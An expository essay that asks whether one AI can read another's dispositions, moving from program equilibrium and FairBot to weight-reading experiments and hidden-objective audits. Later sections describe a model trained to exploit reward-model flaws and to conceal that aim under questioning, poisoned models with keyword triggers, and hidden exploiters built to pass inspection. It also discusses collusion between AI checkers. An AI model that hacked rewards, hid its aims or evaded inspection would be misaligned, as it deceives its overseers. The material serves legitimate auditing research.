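# Hidden-objective audits and deception probes as evidence on whether one AI can read another's dispositions

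## Why cooperation might depend on reading another agent

Open-source game theory studies players, usually computer programs, that can read one another's source code before they act. The field starts from an old puzzle in which two self-interested parties would both gain by cooperating, but each would gain more by cheating a cooperative partner, so both cheat and end up worse off. A player that can see what its partner is going to do can avoid this outcome by making its own cooperation depend on what it sees.

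Whether current AI systems could cooperate by reading each other's dispositions is an empirical question. A large language model is a neural network whose outputs depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and nobody writes by hand. To decide whether to cooperate with such a system by inspecting it, an agent would have to learn its disposition, meaning what it would do across situations, including ones it has not yet met. In experiments close to this problem, researchers have trained models to pursue a hidden objective and asked investigators to find it, and have built detectors that look for deception in a network's internal state. Most of this work aims to help human overseers judge whether a model is safe to use. An agent choosing its partners would need the same skill, and would have to use it on partners that could benefit from being misread.

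### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

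If the other player cooperates, a player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the other player defects, the player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better by one point either way, so a player does not need to guess what the other will do. Game theorists say that defection dominates. Both players reason this way and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

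In a one-shot game, players cannot punish a defector in a later round, and the payoffs already include whatever a good reputation is worth.

An equivalent description of the table makes the later arithmetic easier. Each player starts with 1 point. A player who cooperates loses 1 point, and the other player gains 2.

### Programs that read each other

Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's code before making the choice. The oldest solution is a program that compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the idea to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, with later versions by Rubinstein and by Tennenholtz. If both players submit this program, both get 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defecting opponent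 and gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different program, and cooperation is stable even though the game has only one round.

Cooperation based on identical program text is stable only among exact copies. Critch points out that one program will defect against the other if the other has an added comment, which doesn't change its behavior, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A player cares about how its opponent will act, and identical text is a poor test of that because it rejects every partner that would behave the same way but is written differently.

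Proof-based programs fix this by trying to establish how the opponent will behave. The best-known one, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to some fixed length k, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. FairBot therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since the proof is short, and defects against one that always defects, since no such proof exists.

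Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this result is much less obvious. Each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. By Critch's account, all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the answer wrong at first, as did he.

The reason is Löb's theorem. For any statement P, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If a short enough proof of P exists, the search will find it and FairBot will cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this conditional from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. The search finds that proof, and both programs cooperate. The classical theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching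 at some point. Critch proved a bounded version of the theorem, which holds once k is large enough.

The two programs in this argument don't need to share any text. Critch's result covers any pair of programs in which each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Oesterheld goes further, using four programs with different designs, including one that runs its opponent instead of reasoning about it. Simulation can partly substitute for reading, as can a measure of similarity. With suitable settings, all four programs cooperate with one another, but the copy-based program cooperates with none of them.

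Two rates describe how accurate any such reader is. The pass rate, h, is the share of honest cooperators it accepts, and the miss rate, m, is the share of exploiters it wrongly accepts. The copy-based program has a miss rate of zero, because an exact copy cannot be an exploiter, but its pass rate is close to zero in any varied population. FairBot also has a miss rate of zero, provided its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Its pass rate depends on whether cooperative opponents are simple enough for a short proof. The theory is attractive because FairBot can combine a miss rate of zero with a high pass rate, and this combination depends entirely on proof.

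### Why weights are not source code in the useful sense

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) lists model weights, software code, company bylaws and constitutions among the things that can serve as a program in this theory. Including weights is formally correct, because the weights and the network's layout together determine what the network computes. An agent can also apply the copy test to two files of weights without understanding either.

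The similarity between FairBot and a neural network does not extend to proof. Someone reading FairBot's code can find the line that determines whether it cooperates and reason from it, but a network has no such line. A model that keeps its agreements and one that breaks them run the same instructions (multiply, add, apply a simple function, repeat). They differ only in their weights, and hardly any single weight has a meaning that a reader could look up. Someone could therefore read every weight exactly and still have no idea what the network will do when keeping an agreement becomes disadvantageous.

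A reader who holds the weights can run the network, but each run shows how it responds to only one input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word-pieces that a language model takes in), there are about 10^470 different inputs of 100 tokens, so tests can only sample from them. A proof would cover them all, but no known method produces short proofs about how a large language model will treat its partners. The same weights can also act quite differently under different instructions, so in practice the "program" that a partner would need to read includes the prompt and whatever tools and other software surround the model.

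Duclaux and colleagues model the remaining case, partial reading, by giving a program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might be, and a "transparency map" determines which belief goes with each opponent. A map that always identifies the true program gives ordinary open-source game theory, while one that returns the same belief for every opponent reveals nothing and gives the plain Prisoner's Dilemma. In experiments with this model, greater transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that a simulated evolutionary process selected. The researchers regard this as a danger because the cooperation they have in mind is collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another. Their model takes the map as given, however, so finding out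 how much a trained network actually reveals requires experiments on networks.

### The hidden exploiter

Partial reading faces an old objection. Once some agents cooperate with any partner that looks cooperative, other agents benefit from looking cooperative. An honest cooperator that passes inspection earns 2 from a cooperating partner, while a hidden exploiter, an agent that passes inspection as a cooperator and then defects, earns 3. Inspecting partners therefore creates a reward for defeating the inspection, and that reward goes to the agents the inspection was meant to keep out.

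No exploiter can make a false statement about its code provable in a sound proof system, as long as the code it submits is the code that runs. But any method that infers a disposition from signs can be fooled, because an agent can show the signs without having the disposition. A hidden exploiter does not even have to pretend all the time. It can sincerely cooperate in every situation an inspector thinks to test and defect in one the inspector did not think of, perhaps because the stakes there are higher.

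The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* raises a related doubt about people. Even if a player's intention to cooperate is completely visible, it is unclear why the player would carry it out if defecting would benefit the player more when the time comes to act. The philosopher Peter Danielson avoids this problem by treating the player as an algorithm. The other side then inspects the same thing that will produce the action, and the player has no separate self that could later override it. In this respect, neural networks resemble Danielson's algorithms more than they resemble people. Apart from what the prompt and surroundings contribute, an exploiter's readiness to defect must be somewhere in its weights. This gives some reason to hope that inspection could reveal it, but doesn't show how to find it.

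The objection also allows for some errors. Cooperators may mistake a few exploiters for honest agents and still come out ahead if enough of the agents they meet are honest, and the number needed can be calculated.

### How accurate the reading must be

The form of the calculation comes from the philosopher David Gauthier, who tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a purely self-interested agent has reason to keep its agreements, even when it could gain by breaking one. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser takes whatever option pays best at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, and otherwise acts in its own interest. Uzan-Milofsky (2006) recounts in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* that an earlier version treated agents as transparent, so the two kinds always recognised each other, and that Gauthier changed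 this after Derek Parfit pointed out the assumption. In the book, agents are translucent, meaning that others can identify their disposition with reasonable accuracy but never with certainty.

The argument can be stated in terms of pass rates and miss rates, using a simple model in which a share r of agents are cooperators and the rest always defect. Agents meet at random. A cooperator reads each partner and cooperates with those it accepts, and each read is independent of the others.

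Take a cooperator first. With probability r its partner is also a cooperator. The partner accepts it with probability h, which is worth 2h, and it accepts the partner with probability h, which costs it h. The net gain is h. With probability 1 − r the partner is an exploiter. The cooperator then accepts it with probability m, pays 1 point each time it does so, and gets nothing back. Adding the 1 point that everyone starts with, a cooperator earns on average

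1 + rh − (1 − r)m = 1 + rh − m + rm.

An exploiter never pays for anything. With probability r it meets a cooperator, who accepts it with probability m and hands it 2 points. It earns on average

1 + 2rm.

Cooperators do better when rh − m + rm is greater than 2rm, that is, when rh is greater than m(1 + r). Dividing both sides by rm gives the condition

h/m > (1 + r)/r.

| Share of cooperators (r) | h/m must exceed | Highest tolerable m if h = 0.9 |
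|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 2.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.08 |

A fairly poor reader is good enough when nearly everyone is honest, but a reader must be much better when cooperators are rare. The required ratio grows without limit as r approaches zero, since a lone cooperator meets only exploiters. The ratio must be above 2 however honest the population is.

With a reader that has h = 0.9 and m = 0.1, cooperators earn more than exploiters only if they make up more than one in eight of the population. When half the population are cooperators, they earn 1.40 on average and exploiters earn 1.10. When only one in ten are cooperators, they earn exactly 1.00, which is what everyone would earn if nobody ever cooperated, while exploiters earn 1.02. If agents tend to copy whatever earns more, cooperation spreads from any starting share above one in eight and dies out from any share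 below it, so it is much harder to start than to keep going.

The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. Oesterheld's version of the dilemma has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperating still lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 but raises its partner's by 3. The thresholds fall to about 1.6, 2 and 6 for the same three populations. More generally, if cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, the condition is h/m > [rb + (1 − r)c] / [r(b − c)].

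According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier used a slightly different measure, the ratio p/q. Here p is the probability that constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q is the probability that they fail to recognise a straightforward maximiser, who recognises and exploits them. These are probabilities of what happens in an encounter, whereas h and m describe a single read. In Uzan-Milofsky's account, as in the table, p/q can be small where constrained maximisers are common, but it has to be larger the rarer they are. With the payoffs used here, a cooperator earns 1 + rp − (1 − r)q and an exploiter earns 1 + 2rq, which gives the same threshold, (1 + r)/r.

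The two versions agree because of the payoffs used here. When two cooperators read each other independently, one will sometimes accept while the other refuses. At h = 0.9 this happens in 18% of their meetings, and the one that accepted gets 0 while the other gets 3. Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* adds accidental exploitation of this kind to Gauthier's model. Here it makes no difference on average, because the mean of 0 and 3 is exactly halfway between the 1 of mutual defection and the 2 of mutual cooperation. If the mean were not halfway, the exploitation would change the average payoff.

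*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) raises more serious problems. It corrects an early statement by Gauthier, who had inferred that constrained maximisation benefits an agent because it gives the agent some chance of entering agreements. As the one-in-ten population shows, that chance has to be large enough for the gains to outweigh the losses from exploitation. The same paper argues that the players must also have common knowledge of how good each one is at detecting dispositions. The formula makes the reason fairly clear. A cooperator's gains depend on other agents' ability to see that it is honest, and its losses depend on its own ability to spot exploiters, so an agent that knows only its own accuracy cannot tell whether honesty will benefit it.

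Franssen's main objection is that Gauthier's argument works only for a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. Two rational actors who each choose a disposition with the other's choice in view face a different problem. The objection applies less to trained networks than to people, because a network's weights stay fixed while it is in use. But someone chose to train and deploy the network, and that choice is strategic in the way Franssen describes.

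Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier needs cooperators to exclude defectors but never quite explains how they would do it. An athlete who suspects one rival of taking steroids, for example, cannot take them against that rival alone, because they would affect his competition with everyone. The derivation above avoids this difficulty because its agents meet in pairs, so refusing one partner does not harm an agent's dealings with the next. In a shared project, how accurately agents must read each other could be quite different.

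The assumption that reads are independent is at least as doubtful. Suppose a reader misses one exploiter in twenty. If the misses are random, each exploiter gets through 5% of the time and earns 1 + 0.1r on average. But if they depend on something in the exploiter's weights, one exploiter in twenty gets through every time and earns 1 + 2r, which is more than any cooperator can earn with any reader. Because weights are easy to copy, whoever finds an exploiter that passes can deploy it a million times, and the effective miss rate will climb from 0.05 towards 1 without any change in the reader. The relevant m is therefore the miss rate against exploiters selected for passing, and a rate measured on a random batch may be far too low.

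Later game theorists have used "translucent" in a related but distinct sense. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), a player may believe that if she switched strategy, the other player would switch too, and such players can reach considerably more efficient outcomes than opaque ones. That framework concerns what players believe about being seen, whereas the h/m condition concerns how well they actually see.

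### Tools for reading a network

Researchers divide their methods by the access they need. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. The investigator asks questions, sets up situations and studies the replies. White-box methods also use the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. In a large language model, the activations for one token at one layer are a list of several thousand numbers, and a single reply can involve millions of these lists.

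A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property such as lying. To build one, a researcher records activations while the model lies and while it tells the truth, labels the examples, and fits a simple formula that gives high scores to the lies. The formula then scores new inputs, and those above a cut-off are classified as lies. A probe is fast and takes little compute, but it may detect something that accompanied lying in the labelled examples rather than lying itself.

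The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. An AUROC does not determine h/m, because h and m both depend on the cut-off. Suppose the scores of honest and exploitative agents follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.9. A cut-off that accepts 90% of cooperators also accepts about 30% of exploiters, a ratio of 3, which is barely enough in an evenly split population. A stricter cut-off that accepts only half of the cooperators accepts 3.5% of exploiters, which raises the ratio to about 14. That would be enough even in the one-in-ten case, but cooperators would turn away half of their honest partners and earn an average of only 1.02. The higher ratio would also depend on the far tail of the exploiters' curve, where data are scarce and where a hidden exploiter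 would try to score.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and try to name what those texts have in common. They do not have to decide in advance what to look for, which helps when the hidden disposition could be anything. But the rebuilding is imperfect, many features have no clear meaning, and a person or another model has to pick out the relevant ones from a very long list.

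An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. An investigator feeds it activations from the model under study and asks, for instance, what goal that model is pursuing. An oracle comes closer than a probe to providing what an agent would want to know about a prospective partner, because it can be asked about a disposition as a whole. But the oracle is itself a trained network, and its answer may be a guess even when it is fluent.

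To measure h or m for any of these tools, researchers have to know which models are really exploiters. They therefore test detection methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In an auditing game, investigators who do not know what flaw was implanted try to find it, sometimes with white-box tools. One drawback is that a flaw implanted on purpose, in a short extra round of training, may leave traces that a disposition acquired in the ordinary way would not.

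## Reading a game strategy from the weights of a small network

Program equilibrium assumes that a player can use its opponent's code to predict how the opponent will act. For a very small neural network, a reader can do something similar with the weights. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, gave a language model the weights of networks that play repeated games and asked it to identify each network's strategy. Each network has 1,218 weights, few enough for the language model to read as text, and the strategies are simple enough for Crayton to check every answer exactly.

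### Tit-for-tat as a two-state machine

In a repeated game the same players meet round after round, so a strategy has to specify an action after everything the opponent might have done so far. The number of possible histories doubles with each round, but a finite-state machine covers them all with a short table. At any moment the machine is in one of a few states. The state determines its action, and the opponent's action determines the next state. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs two states:

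| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |

If the opponent cooperates, defects twice and cooperates again, the machine passes through states 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, so its first five moves are cooperate, cooperate, defect, defect, cooperate. The table is a complete reading of the strategy, because it determines what tit-for-tat does in any round against any opponent. A prospective partner can also use the table to calculate its own best reply. With the payoffs from the previous section, a partner that defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 3 and 0 over two rounds, instead of the 2 and 2 it would get by cooperating in both.

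Crayton's networks store such machines in a form that is harder to read. In each round, a network takes the opponent's last action and its own internal values from the previous round, and computes new internal values and an action. It has three inputs (one for each of the opponent's two possible actions and one that marks the first round), 32 hidden units and two outputs. It therefore has 96 input weights, 1,024 weights between hidden units, 64 output weights and 34 constants, for a total of 1,218 numbers.

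One hidden unit would be enough for a network to play tit-for-tat. The unit switches on when the opponent has just defected, and the network defects whenever the unit is on. Adding a weight from that unit to itself, large enough to keep it on once it switches on, makes the network defect forever after the opponent's first defection, a strategy known as grim. Two partners that an agent should treat very differently can differ in only one weight, so rough statistics about the weights are unlikely to separate them. Crayton found that a fingerprint of 22 summary statistics could not distinguish tit-for-tat from grim, or either of them from a network with shuffled weights.

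### Three kinds of network and an exact score

Crayton produced the networks in three ways. Some came from a compiler, which translates a machine into weights by a fixed plan that remains visible in them. For others, Crayton reordered, rescaled and padded the hidden units of compiled networks, which hides the plan without changing the network's behaviour. Crayton trained the rest by gradient descent on examples of the target strategy's play. These are the closest to language models, since nobody designed their weights. Crayton checked every network against its target before using it and dropped those that failed, which removed the trained versions of the two largest machines.

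The reader was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Crayton describes as a mid-size open model. It had one reply per question and no tools, so it could not run the networks. In the first of four tasks, it had to give a network's action after each of the fifteen possible histories of up to three opponent moves, including the empty history. In the second, it had to write out the whole state machine, which Crayton then compared with the network on all 2,047 opponent sequences of up to ten moves.

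A network that plays tit-for-tat for eleven rounds and defects from the twelfth onwards would match tit-for-tat on all 2,047 histories, so a perfect match does not rule out a hidden exploiter. Crayton therefore also checked whether the submitted machine was identical to the target, apart from the numbering of its states. This check is possible only because the experimenter knows the target.

The other two tasks were to write a network that plays optimally against a stated mix of opponents, and to repair one that plays badly. Here the score is the policy's expected payoff. If opponent i turns up with probability pᵢ and the game continues after each round with probability δ = 0.9, the value of a policy is

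V = Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − δ) Σₜ δᵗ A(aₜ, oₜ),

where A(aₜ, oₜ) is the payoff in round t. Suppose half of the opponents play tit-for-tat and half always defect, with the same payoffs as before. Always defecting is then worth 1.10, and tit-for-tat is worth 1.45. The best policy is worth 1.46. It defects in the first round, and from then on it cooperates forever if the opponent opened with cooperation and defects forever if not. An experimenter who estimated these values from sampled games could easily miss a gap of 0.01. Crayton computed the optimum and counted a policy as successful only if it came within a billionth of it.

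### How well the model read the strategies

The model gave all fifteen actions correctly in 34 of 36 replies. Both failures were on the same network, and in both the model listed the right actions shifted by one position. It recovered the state machine in 62 of 66 replies, and 61 of those machines matched the target exactly, ignoring how the states were numbered. For tit-for-tat, it reproduced every entry of the two-state table. Its only substantive error was a machine with 36 states for a strategy that needs two.

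The compiler's tidy layout does not explain this success. On the six machines that Crayton could produce in all three ways, the model recovered 16 of 18 from compiled weights, 18 of 18 from rearranged weights and 18 of 18 from trained ones. Memory of famous strategies does not explain it either, at least in the writing task. No familiar strategy was optimal on 17 of that task's 20 problems, yet the model found an optimal policy for all 20 when it could state the policy as a machine, and for 13 when it had to write out every weight.

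The 66 replies come from three attempts at each of 22 networks, which implement only eight different machines. The 95% interval for the recovery rate, 85% to 98%, counts every reply as a separate trial, so it is probably too narrow. The paper has one author, who tested one reading model. None of the strategies it describes was designed to look cooperative and then exploit a partner, so the success rate provides little evidence about the miss rate m.

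The model did much worse on the repair task. Crayton took a good network and changed its action in one state by altering two output weights. The model had to name the shortest sequence of opponent moves after which the network plays wrongly, and then correct the fault. It diagnosed the fault in 5 of 18 replies, repaired it in 4, and did both in only 2. It typically changed one weight, and all four repairs were single-weight edits that produced a different optimal policy, so a successful repair did not show that the model had understood the fault. Crayton's prompt had described the change as "in one output". Clearer wording led the model to edit two weights more often, but it then repaired only 2 of 18.

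These failures are surprising, because the model could recover a machine from weights and could also work out the best policy for a population. To find the fault, it had to do both and compare the results. An agent that wants to know when a partner will betray it has to make a similar comparison, but 18 replies on six networks are weak evidence about how hard this comparison is.

### Reading weights and asking questions

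An agent could also try to learn a partner's strategy by presenting it with histories and recording what it does. Crayton tested a simple search that proposes machines and adjusts them to fit the answers. The search was given the correct number of states. It recovered 1 of 8 machines with 4 queries, 5 with 16, 6 with 64 and all 8 with 256. The language model did nearly as well with no queries.

Crayton calls this search a floor, since stronger query-based methods have existed for decades. The standard one is Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which uses two kinds of query. A membership query returns the system's response to one sequence. An equivalence query presents a complete hypothesis and returns either confirmation or a sequence on which the hypothesis is wrong. The number of queries the algorithm needs grows only polynomially. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav applied it to trained recurrent networks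 in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. For equivalence queries, they built a simplified finite model of the network and checked the hypothesis against it.

The equivalence query is the harder one for an agent inspecting a stranger, because the agent cannot rely on anyone to answer it. A known limit on the number of states can replace the query. If the agent knows that its partner has at most two states, it can identify tit-for-tat with certainty by testing the seven histories of up to two moves, because any two machines of that size that agree on those seven agree on every history. Without such a limit, no number of queries is enough, because the partner may count rounds and change its behavior one round after the longest history tested. Inspecting the weights can in principle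 reveal this, because they contain the counter.

When a network hides nothing, access to its weights may add little to what its predictions reveal. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patient records containing a planted statistical relationship and asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to find it. Without tools, Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found one kind of relationship in three of three attempts and another in only one of three. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did just as well when the tool gave it the network's predictions but not the weights. Astra had failed without tools because it could not carry out long calculations reliably. *Weight Oracles* (2026) reports the same limitation in a language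 model trained to simulate small networks from their weights.

### Larger networks

Crayton's experiment follows work by Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab at MIT, whose blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* appeared in November 2026. They gave Astra the weights of several kinds of network and asked what each had learned to do. According to Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Astra named the video game each of four networks played and the shape each of three image generators drew. It also identified the training language of three character-level language models of about 7 million weights. The networks were still thousands of times smaller than Astra, as Hindustan Times pointed out in *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*.

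Naming a game is a much weaker test than recovering a strategy. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the game experiment and got the right name in all 12 attempts, with performance falling to chance when they shuffled the weights. But much of the answer was visible in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the board and a known type of object, so a simple heat map shows a person where the paddle or the maze is. When the researchers trained networks on three games of their own, Astra recovered the layouts but usually missed how the games worked. For example, it located all nine holes in a version of Whac-A-Mole but inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them, when a separate action whacks them.

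When the weights did not provide enough information, the models reading them often guessed something familiar. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, networks trained on four standard control tasks, and in 26 of 28 attempts it named the one task whose usual numbers of inputs and outputs matched the network's. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found that the same model mistook a satellite-image classifier for one trained on a well-known set of animal and vehicle photographs. An agent that judged partners this way would assume that a stranger had the strategy of whichever known agent it resembled, so it could miss an exploiter that resembled a cooperative agent.

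The MIT researchers also tested disposition directly. They trained pairs of small language models, each with 270 million weights, with one model in each pair honest and the other sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Astra failed in all four attempts to identify the sycophantic model from the weights alone. It succeeded on all three pairs once it could write prompts and see which earlier words the models drew on as they processed them. In Kundu's replication, Claude got six out of six from the weights alone, with the vocabulary supplied and a Python session for calculations on the weights. The two results are hard to reconcile on so few attempts, and both Astra and Claude knew which trait to look for and had an honest model for comparison.

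Goworek and colleagues gave Astra less help. They trained language models of 190 million weights, poisoning some so that a keyword would make them produce gibberish, and told Astra that one of two models was poisoned. Astra read the weights as text, without running any code. It picked the poisoned model in 10 of 10 attempts when the poison had been present throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when the researchers had added it afterwards, which is not clearly better than guessing. It never found the keyword or described what the keyword did. An agent choosing a partner would need to know both, and would usually have no clean copy of the partner to compare it with.

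### What language models lack

The most obvious obstacle is size. Kundu measured about 2.6 tokens per weight in the most compact text format. At that rate, one of Crayton's networks takes up about 3,200 tokens, while a language model with 0.8 billion weights, small by current standards, would take up about 2 billion. No reader could go through that many in one reply, so it would have to choose which weights to read, and it could miss the ones behind a hidden exploiter's readiness to defect.

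Crayton's networks also receive one of only two possible moves each round, so the table for a tit-for-tat machine needs just two entries per state, one for each move. A comparable table for a language model would need an entry for every possible message, or for every group of messages that the model treats alike, and most of the effort would go into finding the right groups.

There may also be no short program to recover. Every one of Crayton's networks, including the trained ones, had a small machine behind it by construction. Many tasks people use networks for seem to have no such short description. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write networks that recognise handwritten digits, without any training, they averaged 50% accuracy, against 97% for a trained network of the same design. Astra could put its rules for what digits look like into weights, but those rules captured only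 part of what training finds. How a language model treats a partner may be more like recognising digits than like tit-for-tat. If so, an accurate description of its disposition would be very long, and any short one would leave out cases, perhaps including the ones in which it defects.

The last difference is that nobody can check a reading of a language model exactly. Crayton could compare each submitted machine with the one the network implemented. Goworek and colleagues could at least compare Astra's explanations with the poison they had planted, but an agent inspecting an unfamiliar model would have nothing to compare its explanation with. Astra's explanations were wrong even in the ten attempts where it picked the right model. It identified a few rare tokens as the trigger, but these were probably traces of the gibberish that the model had learned to produce.

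## The 2025 auditing game on a model that pleases its reward model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran an auditing game on a language model they had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that aim. Reward models are networks that score a chat model's replies during its training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four teams of people investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 models with other hidden behaviours, reports that three of the four teams found the aim.

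### Invented flaws

Developers usually train a chat model partly on human judgements of its replies. Training produces far more replies than people can read, so developers have people compare a limited number of them and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply a person would prefer. They then adjust the chat model's weights so that its replies score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chat model also learns from the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model slightly overrates replies that agree with the user, the chat model learns to agree, which is one known source of sycophancy.

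The reward-model flaws in the game were fictitious. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which reports a later audit of the same model with new tools, describes it as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with two stages of extra training. In the first stage, the training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, but others could hurt someone, such as an aversion to replies that tell the user to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences when it answered users, and to hide the reason.

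### Why held-out flaws are evidence of an objective

The other five flaws are the best evidence that the model had an objective. Rewarding a model for putting chocolate in recipes may only give it a habit of doing so, and 47 such habits would explain everything it does on the 47 trained flaws. But those habits would give no reason to expect the model to exploit flaws that appear in the documents but that it was never rewarded for exploiting. A general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly, combined with what the model learned from the documents, should lead it to exploit those flaws too.

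This difference matters to anyone choosing a partner, because a list of habits is at best a partial description of a disposition. A reader who has discovered 47 habits can predict the model's behaviour on those 47 topics, but one who has discovered the objective can also predict what the model will do when it learns of a new flaw.

The inference needs a baseline, because a model can pick up a behaviour just by training on descriptions of it. The test is whether the model exploits the held-out flaws even more once training rewards it for exploiting the others. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues ran this test on a publicly downloadable copy of the experiment.

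### The replication on Llama

The replication uses Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Sheshadri and colleagues first trained it on the documents about the 52 flaws. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. They sampled six replies to each prompt, four of them under instructions to maximise a reward model's score. A language model counted how many flaws each reply exploited, and the researchers paired the two replies that exploited the most with the two that exploited the fewest. They used this count as the reward instead of a score from an actual reward model. They tried to remove every example in which a reply exploited one of five held-out flaws or had an opportunity to. Finally, they trained the model to conceal its aim when questioned.

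The researchers wrote 100 test prompts for each of ten flaws, five trained and five held out. The prompts made exploitation easy to spot, for example by asking for a French onion soup recipe, where chocolate would clearly be wrong. DPO raised exploitation of both the trained and the held-out flaws, and the concealment training left it about the same.

When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate the high-scoring replies, it exploited the trained flaws more often than before this stage, but the held-out flaws less often. They suspect that their filter missed some replies that could have exploited a held-out flaw and didn't. Imitating such replies would teach the model restraint, while DPO would not, because it trains the model only on the difference between two replies, and usually neither exploits the held-out flaw. Both methods increased exploitation of the trained flaws, but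 only DPO increased it for the held-out ones, so an inspector who tested only the trained flaws could easily have taken the two models for the same kind of agent.

The model may also have learned something between separate habits and a general objective, namely to do whatever the Oxford paper lists. That rule would cover the held-out flaws without any wider tendency to please reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues tested for this by giving the model a set of news articles, one of which reported a preference new to it, such as a liking for bullet points. The article attributed the preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model that aims at reward-model scores should adopt the preference more often when it is attributed to a reward model. In the original Haiku model, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.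 In the Llama replication it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The case for a general objective is therefore reasonably good for the original model but weak for the replication, whose behaviour fits the narrower rule about as well.

### Asking the model about its aim

One of the 52 invented preferences severely penalises replies that admit flaws in RLHF may have shaped a model's behaviour. Concealment is therefore part of the aim, and a model that tried to please such a reward model would have reason to hide that it was doing so.

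Sheshadri and colleagues measured concealment with an automated interrogator, which held 100 conversations with the model at each stage of training. They counted a confession whenever the model mentioned flaws in reward models. Before the concealment training, the model confessed easily. In one conversation, it explained photosynthesis, gave the efficiency as both 3.5% and odds of 1:28, and ended by recommending documentaries. When asked why, it attributed the odds and the recommendation to flaws in reward models and cited the Oxford study. After the concealment training, it answered the same question by calling the odds a helpful way to express probabilities. Confessions fell almost to zero, even when the interrogator already knew what the model was hiding.

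Anyone who talked to the model could still see the strange behaviour, and only the explanation had disappeared. An investigator could therefore work backwards from the chocolate and the odds. A hidden exploiter that behaves normally until it defects would give an investigator no such starting point.

Two less direct techniques had worked on the original model. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply revealed something about reward-model flaws in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text that describes the assistant from outside did so in 11.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each technique 100 times on the replication, and both essentially failed once the model had been through concealment training. The first failure is only weak evidence that the models differ, because a technique with a 1.2% success rate would fail 100 times in a row about 30% of the time.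 At an 11.4% success rate, the chance of 100 straight failures is below one in 100,000, so the two models do seem to differ.

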